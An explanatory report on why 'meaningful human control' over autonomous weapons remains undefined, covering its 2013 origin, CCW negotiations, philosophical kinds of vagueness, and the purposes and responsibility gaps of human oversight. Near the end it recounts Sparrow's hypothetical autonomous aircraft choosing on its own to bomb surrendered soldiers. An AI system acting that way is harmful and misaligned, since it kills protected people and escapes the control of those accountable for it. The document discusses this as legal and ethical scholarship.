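# Meaningful human control: why ethics and law have not settled what "meaningful" requires

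## Where the phrase came from and what it leaves unsaid

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep an adequate kind and degree of control over systems that can act on their own, above all weapons. The phrase dates from 2013, and diplomats, military lawyers, campaigners and philosophers have since used it mostly in the debate over whether the world needs new law on autonomous weapons. Almost everyone in that debate thinks humans should have some control over such weapons, but they disagree about how much is enough, who has to have it, and over what.

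### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to that of a directive the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) briefly explains. The definition depends on the human's role in choosing targets, not on the machine's sophistication, so quite old machines can seem to meet it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Yet the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), classed such defences as "automatic". It relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who reserves "autonomous" for machines that operate in open, unstructured surroundings.

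In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service found that states, too, still had no agreed definition in use in international forums. Aurel Sari (2026) quotes a newer formula from the chair of the UN expert group on the subject, and it resembles the American one.

Writers on these weapons usually sort them by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch distinguished three positions:

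- Human in the loop: the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command.
- Human on the loop: the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input or interaction.

The labels are useful, but they indicate only where the person is placed, not what the person can do from there. Human Rights Watch recognized this difficulty immediately. It counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is "so limited" that the human might as well be absent.

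The same report gives a good example of weak supervision: C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx that the United States sent to bases in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has a veto. According to Peter Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, the operator has half a second to use it, and few are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. A person in that position has only nominal control, because they are formally part of the process but cannot in practice understand or change what the system does. Half a second is too short for almost any purpose, but five seconds might be enough for some and a minute for others. Whether supervision is "so limited" is therefore a question of degree, and the loop vocabulary includes no way to answer it.

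International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, imposes three duties that matter here. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target or calling the attack off. All three depend on circumstances. A truck that is a lawful target in the morning may be carrying refugees by the afternoon, though its shape and engine heat are the same.

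### The 2013 paper

People were talking about "human control" over weapons before 2013. Experts convened in Berlin by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of its loss in 2010, and the American directive also used the words. The adjective "meaningful" came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons and shares its name with the treaty article on legal review of new weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the organisation with coining the phrase.

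Article 36 used the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. It released the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

The month before, a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note whose writers thought it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting higher human authority. They held that this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the requirements of IHL.

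Article 36 explained how a government could hold both positions. For any weapon that anyone envisages, a human sets some parameters, such as the area, the type of target or the moment of launch. If that counts as human control, then every weapon anyone is likely to build is under human control, and the minister had promised nothing. Article 36 wrote that setting parameters "alone is clearly not sufficient human control", and used the word "meaningful" to exclude that loose reading. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and it sketched some requirements (adequate information, a positive action to start the attack, and accountability) while leaving the list open.

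Article 36 also objected to the ministry's account of the law. The doctrine note said that distinction and proportionality were likely to be hard for a machine, and that handling them would probably require some form of artificial intelligence. Article 36 replied that this would not solve the problem of proportionality. Nobody can explain where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, so someone has to make a moral judgment. If that is right, a person in control of an attack needs a real chance to make that judgment, which she cannot do if she knows nothing about the attack.

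### Why it spread

The phrase spread quickly. By November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) was telling the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, that there should always be meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions". The CCW held its first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. UNIDIR reported that many states there welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work.

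Part of the phrase's appeal was that it let governments postpone a dispute over how to define autonomy. Such disputes soon turn to sensors, software and machines that do not yet exist, and states with different arsenals have reasons to prefer different definitions. Starting from human control let delegates ask what people ought to be doing when their forces attack someone. UNIDIR saw several advantages in the phrase. Governments and publics could use it whatever their technical knowledge, it expressed an aim they might share, and it did not require them to forecast the development of robotics. It also fitted a body of law that already assigns responsibility to human beings.

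The phrase was also easy to endorse. Article 36 itself remarked in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for the November 2013 meeting, that no state was likely to argue for weapons without any human control. Britain had already promised human control in its own parliament, and agreeing that the control should be meaningful committed it to little until someone defined "meaningful".

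There is some evidence that the phrase was left open deliberately. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, worked on the idea from 2014 with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, who had coined the phrase. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay written ten years later for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a prohibition. This is one colleague's recollection, and it is in some tension with the 2013 paper, in which Article 36 wanted a "robust definition" of meaningful human control to be the central focus of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The two aims are compatible if the definition was to come out of the negotiation. But if governments support the phrase because it is open, some will stop supporting it as its definition becomes more precise.

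Article 36 had specified control over individual attacks, because commanders apply the rules of IHL to individual attacks. Almost at once, others dropped the words "over individual attacks" or replaced them, and UNIDIR was soon warning that the phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, over their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack. These demands differ, because an army might keep tight control over a weapon's design, testing and deployment and still have no one consider a particular attack that the weapon makes.

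### Two intuitions and the ground between them

The phrase rests on two intuitions, and the Article 36 memorandum illustrates each with an example. The first is a weapon that roams freely and kills people without ever reporting back to a human operator. The second is a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. In a later briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) expressed the second intuition as a minimum requirement that control be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

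In the button case, the person is in the loop by the usual definition, since nothing fires unless she presses the button. She can stop every attack by not pressing it, but she has no basis for deciding whether to press it on a given occasion. The C-RAM operator may understand what the gun is for and what it is shooting at, but he has no time to act on that understanding. So control can be nominal because the person knows too little or because they are powerless to act, and a rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would fix neither problem.

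Most actual weapons, however, lie between these two extremes. Article 36 (2014), in a memorandum for that May's meeting, described sensor-fused munitions, which several armies' suppliers already made. A commander fires one over an area she has chosen. Its sensors search the area for an object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. After launch the commander has no further control over what it hits, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match the profile.

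If the area is small, the search is short, and the commander has good information about what is there, she may be able to predict the result about as well as she could with an ordinary shell. Over a wide area or a long time, she is guessing. Article 36 therefore treated the size and location of the area and the length of the time window as important determinants of control. But size and duration vary by degree, and the two intuitions include no figure for either.

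The surroundings matter as well. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile can search for targets by comparing radar returns with a stored signature. Article 36 noted that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor the engagement until impact, so the missile was fitted with extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target. A degree of control that is adequate against tanks on an unpopulated plain may therefore be inadequate in a populated valley, even with the same missile.

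### "Meaningful" as a placeholder

The fullest early statement of the idea from its originators is Heather Roff and Richard Moyes's 2016 briefing paper for the CCW, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. It turns the two intuitions into premises. The first is that people broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever as unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses a button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that almost nothing follows from these premises about the cases in between. They left open how far the human may be from the act in distance or time, and what makes the control meaningful.

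Roff and Moyes used "meaningful" mainly to indicate that the concept still required collective definition, and for much of their paper they used plain "human control" as a synonym. They thought diplomats who fixated on the word were missing the point, which was that the policy community still had to define the concept. They proposed elements to work from, among them predictable technology and accurate information for the user, but each had to be present to a "sufficient" level, and they conceded that specifying sufficiency might be difficult. They expected the final line to be a political choice, with actors preferring different lines according to their interests.

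UNIDIR suggested that leaving "meaningful" undefined may not be a fault, since the law of war also relies on terms that treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". The comparison has some force, but those terms appear in binding treaties, so governments have to apply them, argue over particular weapons and accept the consequences. No treaty on autonomous weapons has yet made meaningful human control binding in this way.

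Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful without further refinement. The lawyer Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds no clear and enforceable standard in the phrase so far. Roff, in her retrospective essay, complains of "sliding goal posts" and insists that the phrase always referred to rules and processes, never to direct physical control of the weapon, although many people had read it that way.

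Governments have come closer to agreeing on the words than on their consequences. The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing IHL. In November, the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted.

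The phrase therefore has wide support, but there is no agreed standard for telling meaningful control from nominal control. Two officials who both endorse meaningful human control can agree on every fact about a sensor-fused shell's sensors, its search area and the information its commander has, and still disagree about whether she controls it. More engineering data would not settle the disagreement, because they lack a shared view of how much control is enough. The same difficulty arises in writing on self-driving vehicles, medicine and AI in general, where the phrase is now also used. Roff and Moyes laid some of the groundwork for this wider use in 2016, when they set out their elements of control for technology of any kind before turning to weapons.

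## The different ways in which "meaningful" is unclear

Critics often call the phrase vague without saying how it is unclear. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* states that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". But a phrase can be unclear for different reasons, and what helps with one may not help with another. Philosophers of language and law have distinguished at least five kinds of unclarity that matter here. Writers on "meaningful human control" have rarely sorted its problems this way, so applying these distinctions to the phrase is mostly this report's own analysis.

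| Kind of unclarity | What it leaves open here | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline vagueness | How many seconds of review are enough? | An agreed number |
| Missing parameter | Enough for what purpose? Whose control, and over what? | A statement of the purpose, the person and the object |
| Ambiguity | Significant control, effective control, or control that carries moral meaning? | A choice of sense |
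| Open texture | Does the phrase cover a case nobody foresaw? | Someone with authority to decide new cases |
| Essential contestability | Which form of a shared value is the right one? | Perhaps nothing, though argument may improve the rival views |

### Seconds and metres

A word has borderline vagueness when it has clear cases and clear non-cases but no sharp boundary between them. "Bald" is the standard example, because no man becomes bald by losing one particular hair. The C-RAM operator's half second is clearly too short to weigh up an attack, and an hour is probably long enough for most attacks, but no single tenth of a second in between separates too little time from enough. The size of the area a weapon scans raises the same problem. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegates heard about an anti-tank artillery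 round whose sensors scan an area 200 metres across. It had been in service for fifteen years and passed legal review in two states. Anyone who accepts 200 metres will struggle to object to 210, and repeating that small increase eventually leads to two kilometres.

Legislatures deal with this sort of problem by picking a number. A voting age in roughly the right range is better than none, even though people don't suddenly gain political judgment at eighteen. A treaty could likewise set a minimum review time and a maximum search area.

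Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" intervention might mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. That range is too wide to be explained by uncertainty about where a single boundary lies. Ten seconds may be ample for checking that an incoming object is a mortar round and not a helicopter, but far too short for judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. No one can sensibly choose a time limit without first knowing what has to be done within it.

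### A missing parameter

Some words do not make a complete claim until the speaker supplies something else. "Legal" needs a jurisdiction and "enough" needs a purpose. If a cook says only that four eggs are enough, her listener cannot judge the claim because the purpose is missing, not because four is a borderline number. "Meaningful control" leaves at least three things to specify: the purpose of the control, the person who has it, and the thing controlled.

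The most important ambiguity is what the control is for. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on generative AI, adopts the philosopher Davidovic's view that the requirements for meaningful human control depend on its purpose. The purpose in that paper is authorship, so its answer can't be expected to settle how long a gunner should look at a radar screen. Even within a single attack, different purposes can require different things. Suppose a commander signs the order to launch a weapon that she barely understands. Her signature may do much to ensure that someone can be held to account, but it does nothing to keep the weapon from hitting a school bus.

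A claim about meaningful human control can just as easily leave out who has the control. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks whether the operator had meaningful human control. The article calls this the wrong question because it leaves out the designers, the developers and the planner who authorized the weapon's use in that area. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may control a situation over which another has lost control.

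As for what a person must control, Rebecca Crootof (2016) noted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that a person may control aspects of an attack to different degrees: why someone is a target, how the attacker uses force, whom it harms, and when and where the attack happens. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell decides where and roughly when it strikes, but the shell's sensors determine which object it hits.

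A rule of "at least ten seconds" would leave the purpose, the person and the object unspecified. A drafter who specified all three would still have to choose a threshold, because those details don't determine a number.

### Three senses of one word

"Meaningful" is ambiguous: like "bank", it has separate meanings, and at least three matter here. It can mean significant, as in a meaningful pay rise. It can also mean effective. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes the word to stress this sense, so that control is meaningful only if it works, in particular by letting people assign responsibility. Finally, it can describe something that carries meaning for the people in it, such as a ceremony. Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, drew on more than one of these senses. It explained the requirement as control that is "in some way substantial", but defended the word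 partly because it "implies human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

Control can be meaningful in one sense but not in another, as three hypothetical officers show. The first works through a checklist and reliably stops every strike on a wrong target, but he treats the people on his screen as items to check. His control is effective, though it is hard to find moral meaning in it. The second reflects seriously on every death, but her objections reach the weapon after it has fired. The third cancels one strike in five at random, which significantly influences the results but serves no purpose. More time would help only the second officer.

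The remedy for ambiguity is to choose a sense and say so. Holland Michel (2026) does roughly this in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*. He finds "meaningful" too vague, and too passive because an army can have every means of control, including a kill switch, without anyone having a duty to use it. He prefers "mindful", meaning that the user is present, conscious and undistracted. That settles the ambiguity in favour of the user's state of mind, so the officer whose objections come too late would still count as mindful. The change does less to reduce vagueness. Holland Michel considers the bar measurable, but his investigators would ask whether the user met a reasonable standard of mindfulness, and "reasonable" needs a threshold as much as "meaningful" did.

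"Control" is also unclear. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system's actions and power to intervene in them, and proposes to replace it with "command". But Roff has always taken the phrase to refer to rules and processes. On her reading, "control" already includes much of what a commander does, so part of the proposed change would only be a change in wording.

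### Robbins on the three words

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2023) distinguishes several readings of the phrase, without claiming to find its true meaning. "Meaningful" can apply to "human", so that only suitable people qualify. A child cannot supervise a self-driving car, for example, and Robbins says he could not supervise software that reads X-rays. More commonly, "meaningful" applies to "control", which can fall short for psychological reasons or for lack of knowledge. To illustrate the first, he cites research finding that drivers need 8 to 15 seconds, on average, to regain awareness of the situation after the car signals them to take over. To illustrate the second, he describes how Eyal Weizman lost his US visa waiver because an algorithm had classed him as a risk. The analyst handling the case could not explain the result, and more time would not have helped. Robbins's last reading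 treats "the meaningful" as a noun, so that people should keep control over whatever is meaningful in life, such as deciding which films deserve money.

"Human" might describe a style of control, as when chess commentators distinguish a human move from an engine's, in which case a machine could exercise it. Or it might refer to a person: the designer, the operator, the government or the subject. Robbins's example of a subject is a cyclist who relies on catching a driver's eye, which is impossible with a driverless car. "Control" might be over an AI system's training data, its inputs or its outputs, over the settings in which people use it, or over our idea of a good life. Training data can matter a good deal. One skin-cancer detector was trained on 2,436 images for which skin colour was known, and only ten of these showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give less weight to its results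 for dark-skinned patients.

Robbins's inventory usefully shows that the weapons debate covers only one small area, the operator's control over outputs, but it mixes ambiguities with missing parameters. "Control in a human style" and "control by a human" are rival meanings, so a drafter has to choose between them. Which human is meant is a missing parameter, because the word "human" covers the designer, the operator and the government, and "meaningful human control" doesn't specify which one it concerns. A drafter can name several, and Robbins concludes that each of them needs some control.

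### Cases nobody foresaw

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general rules prove indeterminate when unexpected cases arise. The idea goes back to Friedrich Waismann, who, as Thornton notes in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argued that language is necessarily open-textured. Hart's example, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that no one may take a vehicle into the park. The legislators had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, but then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart thought lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unformed. These legislators never considered whether some peace and quiet should give way to children's pleasure. Whoever decides the toy-car case makes that choice, and so makes the rule's aim more definite.

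Open texture differs from borderline vagueness because it involves questions that drafters do not yet face. Drafters already know that review takes time, for example, and could remove some vagueness by setting a minimum. But suppose that a commander appoints one AI system to watch another and to stop it under conditions she has laid down. Roff and Moyes left some room for this in 2016 when they allowed that timely intervention might come from "another system". As in ordinary supervision, the commander sets the conditions and holds the authority, but she does not watch the system herself. Studying the words "meaningful human control" will not show whether this arrangement qualifies.

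A tighter definition can create more problems than it solves. Hart warned that lawmakers who fix a rule's meaning settle future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A requirement that a human approve every action might suit missile strikes, but Crootof thinks it would be a dangerous impediment in cyber defence, where attacks happen faster than people can react. Open-textured terms need someone with the authority to decide new cases. Hart describes legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and then leave an agency to specify what that means. The CCW is poorly suited to this task because it works by consensus.

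Hart also explained why lawmakers sometimes need no open standard. They forbid killing outright, instead of demanding "due respect for human life", because killing nearly always outweighs everything else about a situation. Supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons can be understood as thinking the same about a machine that selects a human target. Those who prefer a standard of adequate control think that whether this is acceptable can depend on the surroundings and the available information.

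*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller. Fuller denied that a rule's wording settles even the easy cases by itself. He imagined a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to cover it. If Fuller was right, we need to know a rule's purpose to decide even the easy cases. Crootof's clear case of meaningful control is a well-trained, informed person who approves everything the weapon does. That case looks less clear if the purpose is to protect troops from a rocket that will land in three seconds.

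### An essentially contested concept?

People who agreed on the purpose and the sense might still disagree because they ranked the elements of good control differently. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought some disputes of this kind are both reasonable and endless. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that it plays best, and no general principle could decide between them.

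For Gallie, an essentially contested concept credits someone with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it. People who use the concept also know that others apply different criteria. Meaningful human control fits this description well. It is a term of approval, and it combines information, time, power to intervene and accountability, which different parties weigh differently. According to Holland Michel, supporters of a total ban want a human hand directly on the trigger, while others would spread control across everyone who develops and deploys the weapon.

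Gallie saw that a word could meet all these conditions merely by being muddled, since people may argue for years over a term that covers two different things. He therefore added two more conditions. Everyone who uses the term must accept the authority of an original exemplar, as democrats look back to a long tradition of revolts against inequality. It must also be plausible that their competition over its use sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

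The phrase does worse on these two conditions. The obvious exemplar is a commander who knows her target and decides on the attack herself, but it is unclear what her achievement consists of, because nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after release, "from slings to long bows to nuclear weapons", as Roff points out in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The two examples behind the phrase, the roaming weapon and the button-presser, are both failures, and agreeing that they are failures does not establish what success would require. The evidence of improvement is mixed. Several organisations have published lists of elements, which is some progress, but Roff saw little added clarity after ten years, and Holland Michel thinks the term has lost meaning as states have argued over it.

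So the phrase, though contested, may not be essentially contested. This matters in practice because negotiators who believe their dispute is endless by nature have little reason to look for a confusion they could clear up.

### Do the parties share a concept?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with opposed views can share the concept, agreeing that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, while holding different conceptions of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Ronald Dworkin gave an everyday example in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly has some examples in mind, but he means fairness itself, not just those examples, so the children may later convince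 him that one of them was mistaken.

The distinction suggests a hopeful reading of the weapons debate, in which everyone shares the concept of meaningful human control but has a different conception of it. Crootof's three imaginary states are a good test of this reading. State X requires informed human approval of each action, State Y requires that an operator oversee the weapon and have a veto, and State Z considers the original programming sufficient. State Z's position is realistic, since Crootof cites a report that a US delegate implied something similar in 2014.

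All three could accept that people must have enough control over weapons to secure whatever makes human control important. But this idea is thinner than Rawls's concept of justice, because it does not say what makes control important. The shared examples help only a little. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* finds broad agreement that it is not enough for a human simply to approve an AI's suggestions. Yet State Z's view, taken literally, would permit a well-programmed weapon to roam freely and never report back, one of the two failures the phrase was coined to exclude.

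Whether X and Z share a concept therefore depends on what each wants control for. If both want to protect civilians, they have a real disagreement about how to do it, and test results could be relevant to it. If X wants a human to take moral responsibility for each death, while Z wants weapons that do what the state intended, they are using the same words for different demands. It would then be better to give the demands separate names than to debate which one is truly meaningful.

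### Would another adjective be clearer?

In 2018, the chair of the UN expert group listed candidate terms that could be combined into 192 phrases, using four verbs, six qualifiers (including "substantive", "appropriate" and "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (from "participation" to "decision"). "Meaningful", "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are all evaluative terms, so applying them requires judging what is good enough. Being evaluative is different from being vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses the two under separate headings. Even if a committee specified an exact review time, choosing that time would require a value judgment.

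Article 36 conceded that any of these adjectives would be vague until someone specified what form of control was necessary. It preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" is tied to context, while "effective" and "sufficient" are driven by outcomes rather than an overarching principle. These differences are real, but not all of them favour "meaningful".

- "Appropriate" adapts well to different weapons and surroundings, but it sets no minimum. The appropriate amount of sugar in a soup may be none, whereas meaningful control cannot be none.
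- "Effective" becomes testable once someone states the aim. But if the aim is accuracy, the most effective arrangement might leave the human with almost nothing to do.
- "Sufficient" implies a threshold and immediately prompts the question "for what?". It also lacks the sense of carrying moral meaning, which removes an ambiguity, though people who care about that sense would count this as a loss.

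Roff argued in a 2016 briefing that "appropriate human judgment", the term the United States prefers, and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing, since under both, people rather than weapons bear the duties of distinction and proportionality. Delegates sometimes treat the adjectives as interchangeable too. For example, a United Nations record (2019) includes the view that human judgment must come close in time to an attack to be "meaningful or appropriate". Roff may well be right about the law that both sides accept, but the two adjectives might still lead a drafter to different requirements where the law gives no answer.

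"Sufficient" is probably the clearest of the four, because readers can easily see that a purpose is missing, but it does not supply that purpose. Longer definitions have a similar limit. Crootof predicted that states which adopted one would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

### Are all such words not vague?

A lawyer might reply that "reasonable", "fair" and "excessive" are just as unclear, and that courts use them every day. Crootof suggests that imprecision may even be the phrase's strength. States find it easier to agree first that everyone has a right to life, and to work out later what this implies for abortion or capital punishment. The law already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", a rule that is clear in extreme cases but leaves room for good-faith disagreement about others. Campaigners argued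 that it covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States answered that self-deactivating and self-destructing mines are not inherently unlawful.

This reply works well for borderline vagueness and open texture, which every general standard has and which seem no worse than usual in "meaningful". But the established standards usually specify what the decision-maker should weigh. On Hart's account, the aim of reasonable care is to avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage. Even the rule on indiscriminate weapons requires that a weapon can be used in a way that separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. Courts and militaries have also had a long time to work on these terms.

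"Meaningful human control" does not specify what to weigh or whose control it concerns. "Human dignity" specifies almost as little, and lawyers are still able to use it. But if two states signed a treaty that required meaningful human control without further detail, one could believe the treaty banned a weapon that the other felt free to build, and both readings would be consistent with the text.

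## What human control is meant to secure

People want human control over weapons for more than one reason, which is probably the best explanation of why nobody has settled what "meaningful" requires. Set out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Control is meaningful only in relation to what it should secure.
2. People want it to secure several things, mainly lawful conduct, someone who can answer for harm, and respect for the dignity of those targeted.
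3. These purposes call for different kinds and amounts of control.
4. There is no agreed ranking of the purposes.
5. Therefore no single threshold follows from the demand for meaningful human control.

Governments could still choose a threshold for meaningful human control, but they could not deduce it from the phrase itself. The argument would also fail if one arrangement happened to satisfy every purpose, because nobody would then need to rank the purposes.

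Some campaigners would reject premise 1. In the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, one of them recalls proposing a "Principle of Human Control" as a new principle, consistent with just war theory and the law of war but not necessarily derivable from either. On this view, human control over killing matters in itself, and it is a mistake to ask what it is for. This could support a flat ban on machines deciding to kill, but it helps less with a sensor-fused shell, where a commander does decide something and people disagree about whether she decides enough. To settle that disagreement, defenders of the principle would have to explain what is valuable about her deciding, which would mean discussing what control is for.

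### What people want control for

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre looked for what the phrase might add to a body of law that already requires distinction and proportionality. Going through what its advocates had written, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found three concerns:

- Accountability: a weapon that normally behaves lawfully might fail and strike the wrong target, and no one would be responsible because no human chose that target.
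- Moral responsibility: machines are not moral agents, so people should remain morally as well as legally responsible for what weapons do. Some advocates add that people ought to make the moral judgment in proportionality even if a machine could make it lawfully.
- Controllability: armies trying to keep up with their rivals might field weapons that are lawful when they work but very dangerous when they don't, since one malfunction could lead to attacks on many wrong targets.

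As an example of the first concern, they cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots.

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that control is meaningful only if people fill three roles. A "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. An "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon's use breaks the law. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

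Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even a weapon with a better average record than soldiers would fail in different situations than they do, so a person could serve as a fail-safe by catching some of its errors. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into taking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that hardly any person would make. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that a person could help. Whether she does depends on how many of the machine's errors she catches and how many of its correct decisions she spoils.

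The two lists overlap less than they seem to. Amoroso and Tamburrini put ordinary compliance with the law first, while Horowitz and Scharre leave it out because they were looking for problems that existing law might not cover. Horowitz and Scharre's "moral responsibility" mostly concerns the person who kills, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's moral agency role mostly concerns respect for the victim. A soldier can therefore be fully morally responsible for a killing even if he showed his victim no respect.

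Jovana Davidovic looked beyond weapons and counted five purposes. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, lists safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. Her main point is that each purpose affects where the human should be and what that human needs to know:

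- For safety, the human belongs wherever tests show that a human reduces errors, which might be at the final decision or only at the decision to deploy. A user may need no more explanation than a list of the situations in which the system tends to fail.
- For responsibility, designers have more freedom about where to put the human, but the person has to understand enough to form a justified belief about what the system will do.
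- For dignity, most accounts require a human to be the last link before the death.
- For democratic engagement, the people affected need some control themselves, for instance enough information for a prisoner to challenge the risk score used in his parole hearing.

The fifth purpose is the appearance of control. Davidovic writes that an institution sometimes gains only from this appearance, as when a back-up driver reassures pedestrians without making an autonomous car any safer. Nominal control would be enough for that purpose. Few people in the weapons debate would call it meaningful, but the example shows how much the requirements can change with the purpose.

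### Who answers for what a machine does

Of the three purposes in premise 2, answerability has the most developed argument behind it, which was first made outside the context of war. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the common view that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had alternatives to choose from. This view works well for ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Users learn what a device will do from its instructions, whether written or simply understood, and control thereby passes from the manufacturer to the user.

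Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nor was it a defect in the usual sense, since anything that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Matthias used "responsibility gap" for the growing class of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and wanted a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

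In a paper also called *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war and drew a harsher conclusion. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulated that the aircraft does this knowingly and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then considered whom we could charge when a machine does it.

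The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and they are no more to blame for those choices than parents are for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is the obvious alternative, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thought a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence its actions without determining them. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

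Sparrow argued that the machine cannot be held responsible either. Holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that we would find morally compelling. No foreseeable weapon has that capacity. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame.

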